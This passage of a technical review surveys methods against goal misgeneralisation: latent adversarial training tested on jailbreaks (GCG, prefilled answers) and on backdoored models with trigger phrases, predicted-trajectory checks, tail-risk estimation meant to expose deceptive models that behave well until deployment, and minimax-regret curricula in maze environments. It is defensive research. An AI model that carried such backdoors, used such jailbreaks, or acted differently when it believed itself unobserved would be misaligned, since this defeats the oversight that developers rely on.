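| Success when the attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
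| Success of GCG, an optimised string of tokens | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Success of GCG combined with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The stronger defence lowered the model's MMLU score by about two and a half points and took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the latent attacks, because the same model also trained on embedding attacks. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the combined method matched or beat a defence trained on GCG strings on all but one measure, using over 700 times fewer passes through the network. The researchers still got a Llama-3 model trained this way to answer a dangerous question by presenting it as curiosity about a history lesson.

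Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors from five language models without using the triggers. Each model gave harmful answers when its input contained a secret trigger phrase. The researchers trained each model to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones, with and without a latent adversary optimised to reverse that preference. They then scored the answers with a reward model, where a higher score means a safer answer. For the model with the trigger "SpyL4bb", the score with the trigger present was −6.95 at first, −1.27 after preference training alone, and 2.78 after training with the latent adversary. Without the trigger, the latent adversary lowered the score slightly, from 4.13 to 3.92. Results for the other four models were broadly similar, though in one of them preference training alone strengthened the backdoor.

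This is the closest experimental counterpart to the RSA-2048 problem, because the trainers removed a conditional behaviour without producing the condition. But they knew roughly what the behaviour was. The backdoors produced harmful answers, and the trainers set the adversary to elicit harmful answers. They would have no such target for a proxy goal that nobody had guessed. An untargeted adversary doesn't need one, but when Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two kinds on jailbreaks, the untargeted one gave similar protection against some attacks and much worse protection against others.

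In another experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the language model Zephyr-7B to lose hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained it up to 20 times on the same two examples of the forgotten material. On average, this recovered 59.9% of the lost performance if the original training had included latent attacks, compared with 74.7% if it had not. The knowledge had largely remained in the network, although latent attacks made it harder to recover. They accordingly say that their results support, but do not confirm, the hypothesis that latent adversarial training removes the circuitry behind a behaviour. All of their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

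### Training on traits instead of harms

Two proposals from 2026 change the adversary's target to undesirable personality traits. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) trains on just 66 statements about personality traits, where earlier work used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples and at least 150,000 benign ones. It is based on a theory that a language model is a mixture of personas, any of which an attack might bring out. The adversary perturbs the model's activations so that its response to a statement conflicts with the desired trait, and training teaches the model to keep to the trait. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses a similar method with statements from a public collection of personality-test items, and its adversary pushes the model to agree with undesirable ones.

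*Latent Personality Alignment* claims that its training generalises better because it never mentions specific harms. If that holds up, it would help with unintended goals, since developers would not have to foresee each kind of misconduct. But the claim depends on the model carrying a trait over from questionnaire answers to its conduct in unfamiliar situations. Goal misgeneralisation puts that transfer in doubt, and a model could learn to give the right answers to questionnaires without acting on them.

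*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the compute needed by finding attacks on a smaller copy of the model, which keeps only the neurons that matter most, and by avoiding updates to all of the model's weights. Finding attacks with less compute allows more training on larger models, but it doesn't establish what a given change to the activations represents.

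### What a perturbed activation stands for

Casper and colleagues point out that real inputs can produce only some of the possible activation patterns, so an adversary that alters activations may create an internal state that no real input would cause. Altering the pixels of an image avoids this problem, because the result is another image, which the model could in principle meet. Casper and colleagues think the method's potential comes from the freedom to alter activations directly, because the adversary can then reach states even when nobody can yet supply the real inputs that would cause them.

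The same freedom makes the protection hard to interpret. If a model responds correctly under every activation change of size up to ε, it will also respond correctly to any future input whose activations fall within ε of those for a training input that calls for the same response. But nobody knows which future situations fall within that distance, because a bound of, say, 6 on the norm of an activation change can't be translated into dates, places or events. A bound that is too small may exclude the states that matter, while training with one that is too large may worsen ordinary performance to protect against states that never occur.

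Goal misgeneralisation poses a difficulty that does not arise in the experiments on jailbreaks and backdoors. A model should refuse a harmful request whatever the adversary does to its activations, so training can safely hold the desired output fixed. In a distinguishing situation, however, the correct action often differs from the one in training. Suppose an adversary altered a CoinRun agent's activations so that its later layers received the signals for a coin in another place. Standard latent adversarial training would still train the agent to go right, because that was the correct action in the original level. This would teach the agent to ignore the coin and so strengthen the proxy goal. To teach the intended goal instead, the trainers would have to know what situation the altered activations represented and what the agent should do in it.

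The method is therefore better suited to preventing a known kind of misconduct than to teaching a model what to pursue. It may also fail on a model that is already deceptive, because the model might spread its trigger through the network in a form that small changes to the activations can't easily set off. Training would then have to start before the deception became established.

### Judging a predicted trajectory

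Some situations are too dangerous to use as tests. An agent that controls industrial machinery might pursue the wrong goal only in an emergency, and staging the emergency could cause the accident that the developers want to prevent. Developers could instead train a second model to predict the agent's trajectory, the sequence of events and actions that would follow if the agent were in charge. A classifier then checks the predicted trajectory for signs of an unintended goal. If it finds any, the developers penalise the agent's policy, train a new version on safer behaviour, and repeat. The loop is the same as in ordinary adversarial training, except that the agent never acts in the dangerous environment.

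An objection from 2026 is that the classifier receives only the predictor's output. If that output omits evidence of an unintended goal, the loop trains the agent to have predicted behaviour that looks harmless, even if its actual behaviour is not. Developers need the predictor because they have no recordings from dangerous situations, so they can check its predictions against recordings only in ordinary ones. Repeated training makes the errors worse because it does not penalise policies whose faults the predictor misses.

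Even an accurate predictor may not be enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a model that predicts what a camera will record. The model may calculate that somebody will tamper with the camera, but the footage it predicts will look normal, so a person who watches it will approve of a bad outcome. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report facts that it has worked out but that its predictions don't reveal.

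One objection is that adversarial training on predicted trajectories is at least as hard as getting a truthful account of events that nobody can check, because it requires such an account. This is a strong argument against any guarantee, but predictions could still be useful in practice, because a predictor that is right about most dangerous situations would reveal many faults. Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, so training the predictor on feedback about the truth of its reports would not guarantee that it reports truthfully.

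### Calculating the risk without a report

The best available response is to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from the network itself, without relying on any model's report. The Alignment Research Center proposed this in its work on tail risk, and expects that work to provide the probability estimates that relaxed adversarial training needs. This probability has an exact mathematical definition, whereas eliciting latent knowledge involves informal concepts, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault.

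The calculation treats the model and a catastrophe detector as one long network, which outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. It starts with a probability distribution over inputs instead of a list of inputs, then approximates the distribution of activations in each layer in turn until it reaches the output, where it estimates the probability of a 1. In the simplest version, every distribution is a multivariate Gaussian, fully specified by a mean for each activation and a covariance for each pair. The adversary adjusts the means and covariances of the inputs to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe, and training adjusts the model to lower it.

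Such an estimate could detect risks too small for any search to find. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 features of the model to be active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But this result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the 20 features always occurred together, the true probability would be one in 100.

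The Alignment Research Center argues that even rough estimates of the probability of a catastrophic action could expose a deceptive model. A model that waits for deployment to act catastrophically will occasionally mistake a test for deployment, perhaps too rarely for anyone to observe. A benign model is far less likely to take a catastrophic action, because such actions are too complex to happen by accident. The estimate therefore only needs to show that the model would act catastrophically on purpose under some conditions.

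A similar argument partly addresses the problem of the tampered camera. A detector that misses nearly all tampering might still catch one attempt in a trillion. If developers could estimate the tiny probability of detected tampering and train the model to reduce it, they might discourage tampering in general without having seen a sophisticated example. This requires a detector with some chance of recognising every kind of catastrophe, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it does not yet know how to build one.

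The method is at an early stage. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tested a much simpler task, estimating how often a language model would output a particular, very unlikely token next. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes such experiments on transformers with one to four layers. He argues that examining a model's internals is more promising than only observing its outputs, because a deceptive model might behave normally until it detected that the year was 2032. So far, the Alignment Research Center has not surpassed importance sampling, a standard technique that draws inputs from a distribution where the rare event is more common, then corrects for the change. Importance sampling still has to produce inputs that cause the event, so it can't help when nobody can produce them.

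RSA-2048 remains a hard case even for a perfect estimator, because any distribution that an adversary could construct today would give the correct factors an astronomically small probability. The estimated risk would be just as small, so training to reduce it would have almost no effect on the model. Hubinger's formula avoids this by conditioning on the factors appearing, but a Gaussian distribution over inputs cannot express that condition.

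## Why an adversary that maximises regret rules out proxy goals in theory

In a simulated game, nobody has to interpret altered activations, because the adversary can build complete levels and the game's reward scores the agent in any of them. The designers still have to choose what the adversary should maximise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose regret, the gap between the return a policy earns in a level and the best return any policy could earn there. They prove that training for a high average return can lead to goal misgeneralisation, but that an agent trained successfully against an ideal regret-maximising adversary would not misgeneralise.

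The rule of making the largest regret as small as possible comes from decision theory. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) credits it to Leonard Savage, who proposed it for decisions where nobody can assign probabilities to the circumstances. The paper also matches other ways of choosing training levels to other such rules. Domain randomisation corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all circumstances as equally likely. An adversary that minimises the agent's return corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst case.

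### Levels, regret and the shift to deployment

A level θ is one complete configuration of the environment. In the main example of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, it is a maze with a layout of walls, a starting square for a mouse and a square containing cheese. The policy π sees the whole level. Its expected return V(π; θ) is the total reward it earns there on average under the intended goal, with later rewards counting slightly less. Its expected regret is

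G(π; θ) = V*(θ) − V(π; θ)

where V*(θ) is again the best return achievable in the level. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy does as well as possible. For a mix of levels Λ, V(π; Λ) and G(π; Λ) are averages over the mix.

The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. A level with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, because every shortest route to the corner is also a shortest route to the cheese. A level with the cheese anywhere else the mouse can reach is distinguishing, because the mouse can pursue the proxy goal optimally by running to the corner and staying there. Fetching the cheese after visiting the corner would also be optimal for the proxy goal, but the definition requires only one such policy that falls short on the intended goal by more than the margin C.

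A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift is an increase in the share of distinguishing levels, from α in training to β in deployment. The shift is most dangerous when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Why high average return permits a proxy goal

Standard reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average return over the training mix, but it rarely reaches the exact maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that training may end on any policy whose average return is within a slack, ε, of the best possible, with returns running from 0 to 1.

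Their Theorem 1 shows that when α is no greater than ε, at least one of the policies that training may end on pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and falls short of the best intended return there by more than βC.

The proof constructs such a policy. In each distinguishing level, it follows a strategy that is optimal for the proxy goal but loses more than C under the intended goal. Such a strategy exists by the definition of a distinguishing level. In every other level, it follows any strategy that is optimal for the proxy goal, which is also optimal for the intended goal. During training, a share α of the levels are distinguishing. The policy loses at most 1 in each of these and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the slack. In deployment, a share β of the levels are distinguishing, and the policy loses more than C in each, so its average loss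 is more than βC.

Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner and stays there, ignoring cheese anywhere else. Suppose also that the cheese is always reachable and that a quick route earns no more than a slow one, so the best return in every level is 1. Let α = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and β = 1. In training, the mouse misses the cheese in one level in 100, so its average return is 0.99. That is 0.01 below the maximum, and training may stop there. In deployment, the cheese is never in the corner, and the mouse earns 0 where it could have earned 1.

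Reducing the slack below α would rule out this mouse but not one with a milder version of the fault. If α were 0.1 and ε were still 0.02, a policy could lose up to 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2 on average in the distinguishing training levels. A mouse could therefore ignore the cheese in a fifth of those levels, and it would fail every time if deployment consisted only of that fifth.

### Why low worst-case regret excludes it

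The minimax expected regret objective is

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

The minimax regret objective has the same form as the one Mądry and colleagues used for image classifiers, with regret in place of loss and mixes of levels in place of changes to pixels. For each policy, the adversary chooses the mix with the highest expected regret. It can give a rare level any weight, so the share α no longer matters.

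By Theorem 2, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its expected return in deployment is within ε of the best possible.

A policy that sees the whole level can act optimally in each one, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has an expected regret of at most ε under every mix of levels the adversary could choose, including the deployment mix.

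The mouse that runs to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is elsewhere. The adversary chooses only levels where the cheese is elsewhere, which gives an expected regret of 1. A mouse that always finds the cheese has a worst-case regret of 0, so a slack of 0.02 excludes the corner-seeking mouse. It would also exclude a mouse that ignored the cheese in just one maze out of a billion, because the adversary could choose that maze every time and the expected regret would again be 1. The slack allows at most a 2% chance of failure in any given maze.

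The proof doesn't use α, β, C or the proxy goal, so it covers every proxy goal, including those nobody has thought of. It also covers lack of skill. This breadth makes the condition hard to meet, because training has to find a policy that is nearly optimal in every level. Christiano thought that nobody could eliminate benign failures, those due to lack of skill, in the worst case. If he was right, real training will meet the condition only in fairly simple environments, though it may get closer in others.

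Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. If a policy is within ε of the best return under every possible deployment mix, its worst-case regret is at most ε. Protection against every possible shift within a set of levels therefore requires a policy with low worst-case regret, though other training methods might find one.

The guarantee weakens gradually if the adversary is imperfect. If the adversary always finds a mix whose regret is within η of the maximum, the bound on the shortfall becomes ε + η. With ε = 0.02 and η = 0.05, the shortfall in deployment would be at most 0.07. But if the adversary never finds a maze with the cheese away from the corner, it misses the maximum by 1 against the corner-seeking mouse, so η is 1 and the bound is useless.

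### Worst-case return and unsolvable levels

Searching for the highest loss works reasonably well for image classifiers, since a slightly altered image still has a correct label that the network could give. The comparable approach for games, in which the adversary looks for the levels where the agent earns least, is less suitable because levels differ much more in what an agent can achieve.

Suppose walls cut off the cheese in one maze. Every policy earns 0 there, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0, and the corner-seeking mouse is as good as a perfect one by that measure. Regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in the unsolvable maze is also 0, so the regret there is 0 and the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. Regret is also 0 on levels the agent has mastered. That leaves the adversary with levels where another policy could do better than the agent.

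Even a solvable level can make worst-case return a poor objective. If the best possible return in the hardest level is 0.3, a policy that earns 0.3 in every level maximises the worst-case return, even if a return of 1 is possible in most of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this result and also trained agents against adversaries that minimised return. In the cheese mazes, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of the adversaries' collections for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of the mazes that the generator produced with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in those ordinary mazes. The researchers suspect that the adversaries kept choosing levels where the agents earned no reward and so had nothing to learn from.

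### When the agent cannot see the whole level

The proof of Theorem 2 relies on a single policy being optimal in every level. Such a policy may not exist if two levels look the same to the agent but require different actions.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes. The correct turn is left in one and right in the other, and the agent cannot tell which maze it is in. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. An agent that turns at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 in both mazes. An agent that favours either side has a higher regret in one of them, so no policy can have a worst-case regret below 1. The agent may also meet ordinary mazes that look different from these two, where it earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing.

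Regret in the ordinary mazes can't exceed 0.9, so an ideal adversary eventually chooses only the T-shaped ones, each half the time. Once the agent turns at random in these, its worst-case regret can't fall further, and the adversary has no reason to choose other mazes. Learning then stalls even if the agent performs very badly in the ordinary mazes, which Beukman and colleagues call regret stagnation. A proxy goal could persist, because even one that caused the maximum regret of 0.9 in every ordinary maze would not raise the worst-case regret.

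Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend Theorem 2 to such environments, but the shortfall in deployment can now be as large as ε + g, where

g = (smallest achievable worst-case regret) − (smallest achievable regret under the deployment mix)

If deployment consists only of the ordinary mazes, and one policy can solve them all, then g = 1 − 0 = 1. The best possible return on those mazes is 0.9, so an agent that fails completely still satisfies the bound.

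To avoid stagnation, Beukman and colleagues replace the single game between agent and adversary with a series of games:

1. The agent and adversary play the ordinary minimax regret game until neither can do better by changing its own strategy.
2. The agent's behaviour is then fixed for every sequence of observations and actions that could occur in the levels the adversary chose.
3. A new game begins on the remaining levels, in which the agent can change only the behaviour that is not yet fixed.
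4. The process repeats until it has covered every level.

In the example, the first game teaches the agent to turn at random in the T-shaped mazes. The next game can then teach it to solve the ordinary mazes, which it can recognise by sight. Beukman and colleagues prove that the agent keeps the lowest possible worst-case regret throughout, and that no new game increases the largest regret on the remaining levels. The agent may still do worse than necessary in a level that at first looks like an earlier one, because it has to act as before until it can tell them apart. Covering every level is also infeasible in practice, but their experimental algorithm, ReMiDi, did much better than standard regret-based training where a lot of regret was unavoidable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest this kind of refinement to repair their weakened bound.

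Partial observation does less harm when some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising worst-case regret then selects such a policy, provided that the gap between the lowest return for success and the highest return for failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group. The cheese maze satisfies this condition. With the discount rate and 128-step limit that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, reaching the cheese earns between about 0.88 and 1, and failing to reach it earns 0. A mouse that reaches the cheese whenever possible therefore has a regret of at most about 0.12, while one that fails in a solvable maze has a regret of at least about 0.88 there. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also notes that, under certain conditions on the reward, an agent in equilibrium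 with a regret-maximising adversary must be able to solve every solvable level. The result of Dennis and colleagues does not apply to the two T-shaped mazes, because no policy can succeed in both.

### What the guarantee assumes

The designers must be able to train the agent on any distinguishing levels the adversary finds. If every available level were non-distinguishing, the corner-seeking mouse would have zero regret in all of them, and no adversary could expose its wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think that simulators and learned models of environments can supply a wide enough range of levels in practice. Friedl and colleagues prove that when goals are indistinguishable in training, the agent may pursue the wrong one elsewhere, even if training always makes it broadly capable and optimal in every training environment.

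The guarantee also holds only if every level in deployment is one the adversary could have chosen during training. The proportions of those levels can change in any way, but the theorem doesn't cover new kinds of level. The reward must also be correct in the levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, because the adversary uses it to calculate regret.

Even if all of these assumptions hold, a return within ε of the best may not be good enough. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparing performance with the optimum does not separate slightly disappointing results from catastrophic ones. Suppose the best possible return is 1 and the return without any agent is 0.99. An agent that earns 0.98 is within 0.02 of the best but has made things worse. Marklund and colleagues therefore measure how far performance falls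 from the value of not deploying an agent towards the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as one in which the state of the world is random. In their toy example these values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that achieved 3.9 would have lost half of the difference. For the mouse, a small ε is therefore reassuring only if the designers know what a loss of ε could involve.

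Finally, the theorems describe which policies meet an objective, but don't predict which one a neural network will learn. Theorem 1 shows that a policy pursuing the proxy goal can count as good enough, but inductive bias and chance determine whether training produces it. If cheese were easier to learn about than corners, a network might learn the intended goal even if α were zero. Theorem 2 excludes the proxy goal only if training finds a policy with nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret, and it does not show that any practical algorithm will. A practical algorithm must also estimate regret, because the best possible return in a level is usually unknown.

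## Regret-based curricula tested in mazes

Practical regret-maximising adversaries have to estimate regret and can search only some of the levels. They are a form of unsupervised environment design, in which an algorithm keeps choosing or altering training environments in response to the current policy, producing a curriculum that nobody planned.

### From PAIRED to replayed levels

Dennis and colleagues introduced the first regret-based method, PAIRED, in 2020. It trains a level generator, the agent and a second agent called the antagonist. Both agents attempt each level, and PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the agent's. The generator learns to maximise this difference, so it gains a lot from a maze where only the antagonist fetches the cheese and nothing from an unsolvable maze, where both agents fail. If both agents learned the same proxy goal, however, the difference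 would be close to zero.

PAIRED's generator is hard to train in practice. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, such generators tend to produce levels that are too similar, and they get only one score for a long series of choices about a level. Methods that select from randomly generated levels usually do better.

Prioritised level replay is the basic method of this kind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested its "robust" version, which works as follows:

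1. The adversary samples a batch of levels from the training mix, runs the current policy in them and estimates its regret in each. The agent does not learn from these attempts.
2. The adversary keeps the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer, which holds 4,096 levels.
3. It draws levels from the buffer, the agent trains on them, and the adversary updates their estimates.
4. The process repeats, with about two rounds of sampling for each round of training.

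The original version also trained the agent on newly sampled levels. The robust version trains it only on levels the adversary has selected, as the minimax regret objective requires.

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, give the usual rule for drawing level i from the buffer:

P(i) = (1 − τ) · wᵢ / Σw + τ · aᵢ / Σa, where wᵢ = (1 / rankᵢ)^(1/β)

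The level with the highest estimated regret has rank 1, and aᵢ measures how long ago the agent last trained on level i. The second term raises the probability of levels the agent hasn't trained on recently, whose regret estimates may be out of date. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set both τ and β to 0.1, so most of the probability goes to the levels with the highest estimated regret.

ACCEL also creates new levels by editing existing ones. After each round of training, it edits copies of the levels just used, estimates the agent's regret in each copy and stores those with high estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied 12 small random edits to each copy. In the cheese mazes, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but in the main experiments it could not move the cheese. One maze with cheese away from the corner could therefore produce many others with the cheese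 in the same place.

### Two estimates of regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues paired each method with two estimators. The first, called max-latest, relies only on the agent's own results:

estimated regret = (highest return yet achieved in the level) − (average return in the latest attempts)

The first estimator is similar to Maximum Monte Carlo, a standard estimate that subtracts the agent's predicted return instead of its latest one. The second estimator, oracle-latest, replaces the highest return yet achieved with the best possible return, which an exact solver calculates from the maze's layout. In the cheese mazes, the solver finds the length d of the shortest path to the cheese, and the best return is 0.999^(d−1). In a maze with keys and chests, it compares 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect the keys and open the chests. Few environments are simple enough to solve exactly,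 so the researchers used the solver to simulate a better estimator than is currently available.

Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away but the mouse runs to the corner and earns nothing. The best possible return is about 0.98, so the solver gives a regret of 0.98. If the mouse once reached the cheese by accident after 50 steps, its highest return so far is about 0.95, so max-latest estimates the regret at 0.95. But if the mouse has never reached the cheese, max-latest estimates the regret at zero, just as it would for an unsolvable maze. The estimator therefore depends on occasional accidental success and would miss an agent that never deviated from the proxy goal.

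### Results in three environments

The researchers built three environments, modelled on earlier ones by Langosco and colleagues. Each is a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls, and the agent sees the whole grid.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese placed at random |
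| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

The classification is approximate, because a random layout sometimes makes the cheese unreachable or puts all the keys along the mouse's route. The share of distinguishing levels in the training mix ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with shares of 0 and 1 as baselines. Agents trained for 200 million steps in the cheese mazes and 400 million in Keys and Chests. The researchers tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

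With domain randomisation, agents misgeneralised in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that misgeneralised were still skilled. They did well in non-distinguishing levels, and in distinguishing levels they were good at reaching the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

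A 1% share still amounts to many mazes. If each of the 256 parallel simulations received a new maze in every round, an agent would see about 1.6 million mazes in 200 million steps, and about 16,000 of them would be distinguishing. In Cheese in the Corner, that was too few to change the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, so the threshold varies between environments.

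Misgeneralisation also depends on how the agent's input represents the goal. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers deliberately made the dish's position easier to learn by encoding it in six input layers and the cheese's position in one. With one layer for each, even agents trained with domain randomisation were fairly robust when the share of distinguishing levels was small. Extra layers for the dish made those agents much more likely to misgeneralise but had little effect on agents trained with the regret methods. The adversaries increased the proportion of distinguishing levels by about the same amount however many layers encoded the dish.

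The regret methods generally needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and estimator prevented goal misgeneralisation at a share of 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact solver was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested. By the same rough calculation, it sampled only about 16 distinguishing mazes per run in the cheese environments at the smallest share. It could succeed with so few because it kept high-regret mazes and made edited copies of them.

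### Where the regret methods failed

The minimax regret theorem holds for any share of distinguishing levels, but most of the practical methods had a threshold below which they, too, produced agents that pursued the proxy goal. As the share fell, the adversaries trained the agents on fewer distinguishing levels, because they can't keep a level that the generator never supplies. This especially limits prioritised level replay, which can repeat a rare level but can't make variants of it. Its combination with max-latest was the least robust overall.

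For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers took one trained agent for each method and share, and tested it in 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. More advanced methods and larger shares generally produced agents that succeeded for more positions, but some agents with a good average return still did badly for some positions, so they had not reached the minimax regret objective. ACCEL's edits may have contributed, since they left the cheese in place, but the experiment did not test this.

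The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with max-latest did worse than domain randomisation because the agent's past results were a poor guide to what it could achieve. In a non-distinguishing level, a mouse with a key has ten chests to find and will sometimes score highly by luck. This is much less likely in a distinguishing level, which has only three chests.

Some invented figures show how this misleads the adversary. Suppose a perfect agent could earn 2.9 in either kind of level. In a distinguishing level, the mouse averages 0.9 and the most it has ever earned is 1, so its estimated regret is 0.1 although its true regret is 2. In a non-distinguishing level, it averages 2.5 and the most it has ever earned is 2.9, so its estimated regret is 0.4. The adversary keeps the non-distinguishing level, where the mouse has much less to learn. ACCEL then fills the buffer with edited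 copies of that level, which may be why the biased estimates harmed ACCEL more than they harmed prioritised level replay. ACCEL did not have this problem with the exact solver.

### What the edits can change

When the training mix contains no distinguishing levels, prioritised level replay has none to select. ACCEL can still succeed if its edits create them, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four rules for editing:

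- The rule from the main experiments never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.
- A second rule ended each series of edits by placing the cheese afresh, in the same proportions as the training mix. At a share of 0.001, about 999 copies in 1,000 would have the cheese in the corner, even if they came from a distinguishing maze. Agents trained with this rule did worse than those trained with the main one, probably because ACCEL could no longer multiply the rare levels it had found.
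- A third rule mixed the first two at random, and its results fell between theirs.
- The last rule always moved the cheese to a random square. It filled the buffer with distinguishing levels even at a share of zero, with either estimator, and could then prevent goal misgeneralisation.

The fourth rule did not require anyone to predict that the mouse would learn to seek the corner, but the designers did have to make the cheese's position editable.

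Distinguishing levels can also help when they are less extreme than those in deployment. In another experiment, the rare distinguishing mazes had the cheese only within a square region around the top-left corner, while the test mazes could have it anywhere. Domain randomisation did badly for every size of region tested. The regret methods selected distinguishing mazes disproportionately often, and in some cases the agents learned to find cheese across the whole grid. The minimax regret theorem does not predict this success, because the adversary could not select many of the test mazes.

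### Longer training

Longer training gives an agent more experience of rare levels without an adversary. Extended runs in Cheese on a Dish, with three random seeds, tested whether this is enough. With rare levels at a share of 0.001, domain randomisation gradually stopped producing misgeneralisation as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. Extra training helped less as the share shrank. Even after 1,500 million steps, domain randomisation was not as robust as most of the regret methods were within 200 million.

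The step counts make the regret methods look slightly more efficient than they are, because they include only training steps. Both methods also run the agent in some levels only to estimate its regret, which, with the settings used, adds about two steps for each training step. They therefore needed roughly 600 million steps in total, still well below 1,500 million. A run in the cheese mazes took about 80 minutes of computing time with a regret method and 40 with domain randomisation.

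### Learnability and newer regret estimates

Other researchers have tried to improve or replace regret estimates, but they do not appear to have tested the resulting methods for goal misgeneralisation. Their experiments measure whether agents solve more levels, which is not enough to show whether an agent has learned the intended goal.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined the two standard estimates of regret, Maximum Monte Carlo and Positive Value Loss, in a simulated robot-navigation task. Positive Value Loss averages how far the agent's results exceed its own predictions, ignoring shortfalls. The researchers took 2,500 levels on which the agent's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and compared each level's scores with its success rate. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with success and had no correlation with how much the agent could still learn.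 Positive Value Loss did a little better but often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the agent predicted poorly because it could see little of its surroundings. Training on regret worked well where they could calculate it exactly.

Sampling for Learnability instead scores levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in the level. This score is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The method typically tests the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. The agent then trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. The method outperformed domain randomisation, prioritised level replay and ACCEL in four sets of tasks.

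Abdel Sadek and colleagues think that learnability might reduce goal misgeneralisation if it leads to more training in distinguishing levels. But learnability could have the opposite effect for an agent that already pursues a proxy goal. Suppose a mouse finds the cheese by accident in 5% of its attempts at a distinguishing maze, where the cheese is not in the corner. The learnability of that maze is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. A maze with cheese in the corner that the mouse solves half the time scores 0.25, so it would rank higher. Max-latest would reverse the order. If each success earns 0.98, its estimates are about 0.93 for the distinguishing maze and 0.49 for the other.

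Learnability in this form also requires each attempt to count as a success or a failure. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) extends learnability to graded outcomes by using the variance of the final score. This measure could apply to Keys and Chests, but the score would vary little for an agent that always wasted the same amount of time on keys.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* addresses a weakness of Maximum Monte Carlo that also affected Keys and Chests. Maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one good attempt at a level, which is unlikely in the hardest levels. The paper's alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage, identifies points where the agent's network predicted a high return and the agent then did worse. This could expose a mouse whose network predicts a reward at the corner. However, to avoid training on unsolvable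 levels, the method assigns zero to any level the agent has never solved, so it would discard a distinguishing level in which the agent always pursued the proxy goal.

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) combines Positive Value Loss with the error of a model that predicts what will happen after each action. It also favours levels that seem to help the agent improve on other levels. In partially observable mazes, its agents solved 22% more levels on average than ACCEL's after the same number of updates. The prediction error may do little to reveal proxy goals, since moving the cheese does not change how the mouse moves through the maze.

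A language model could widen the range of levels beyond what a fixed list of edits allows. Mitsides and colleagues had one write new levels as code for Craftax, a survival game, choosing which existing levels to build on by their learnability. The average return was 17% higher than with the best alternative. Each new level had its own goal, but the game also gave easy rewards for activities such as eating and collecting resources, so the researchers added a large bonus for reaching the goal. Without it, agents pursued the easy rewards, and the language model could not distinguish a level that was too hard from one where the agent was ignoring its goal. The same ambiguity would hamper an adversary that relied on success rates to find goal misgeneralisation. When a language model also writes the goals, the designers have to check that each one rewards what they intended.

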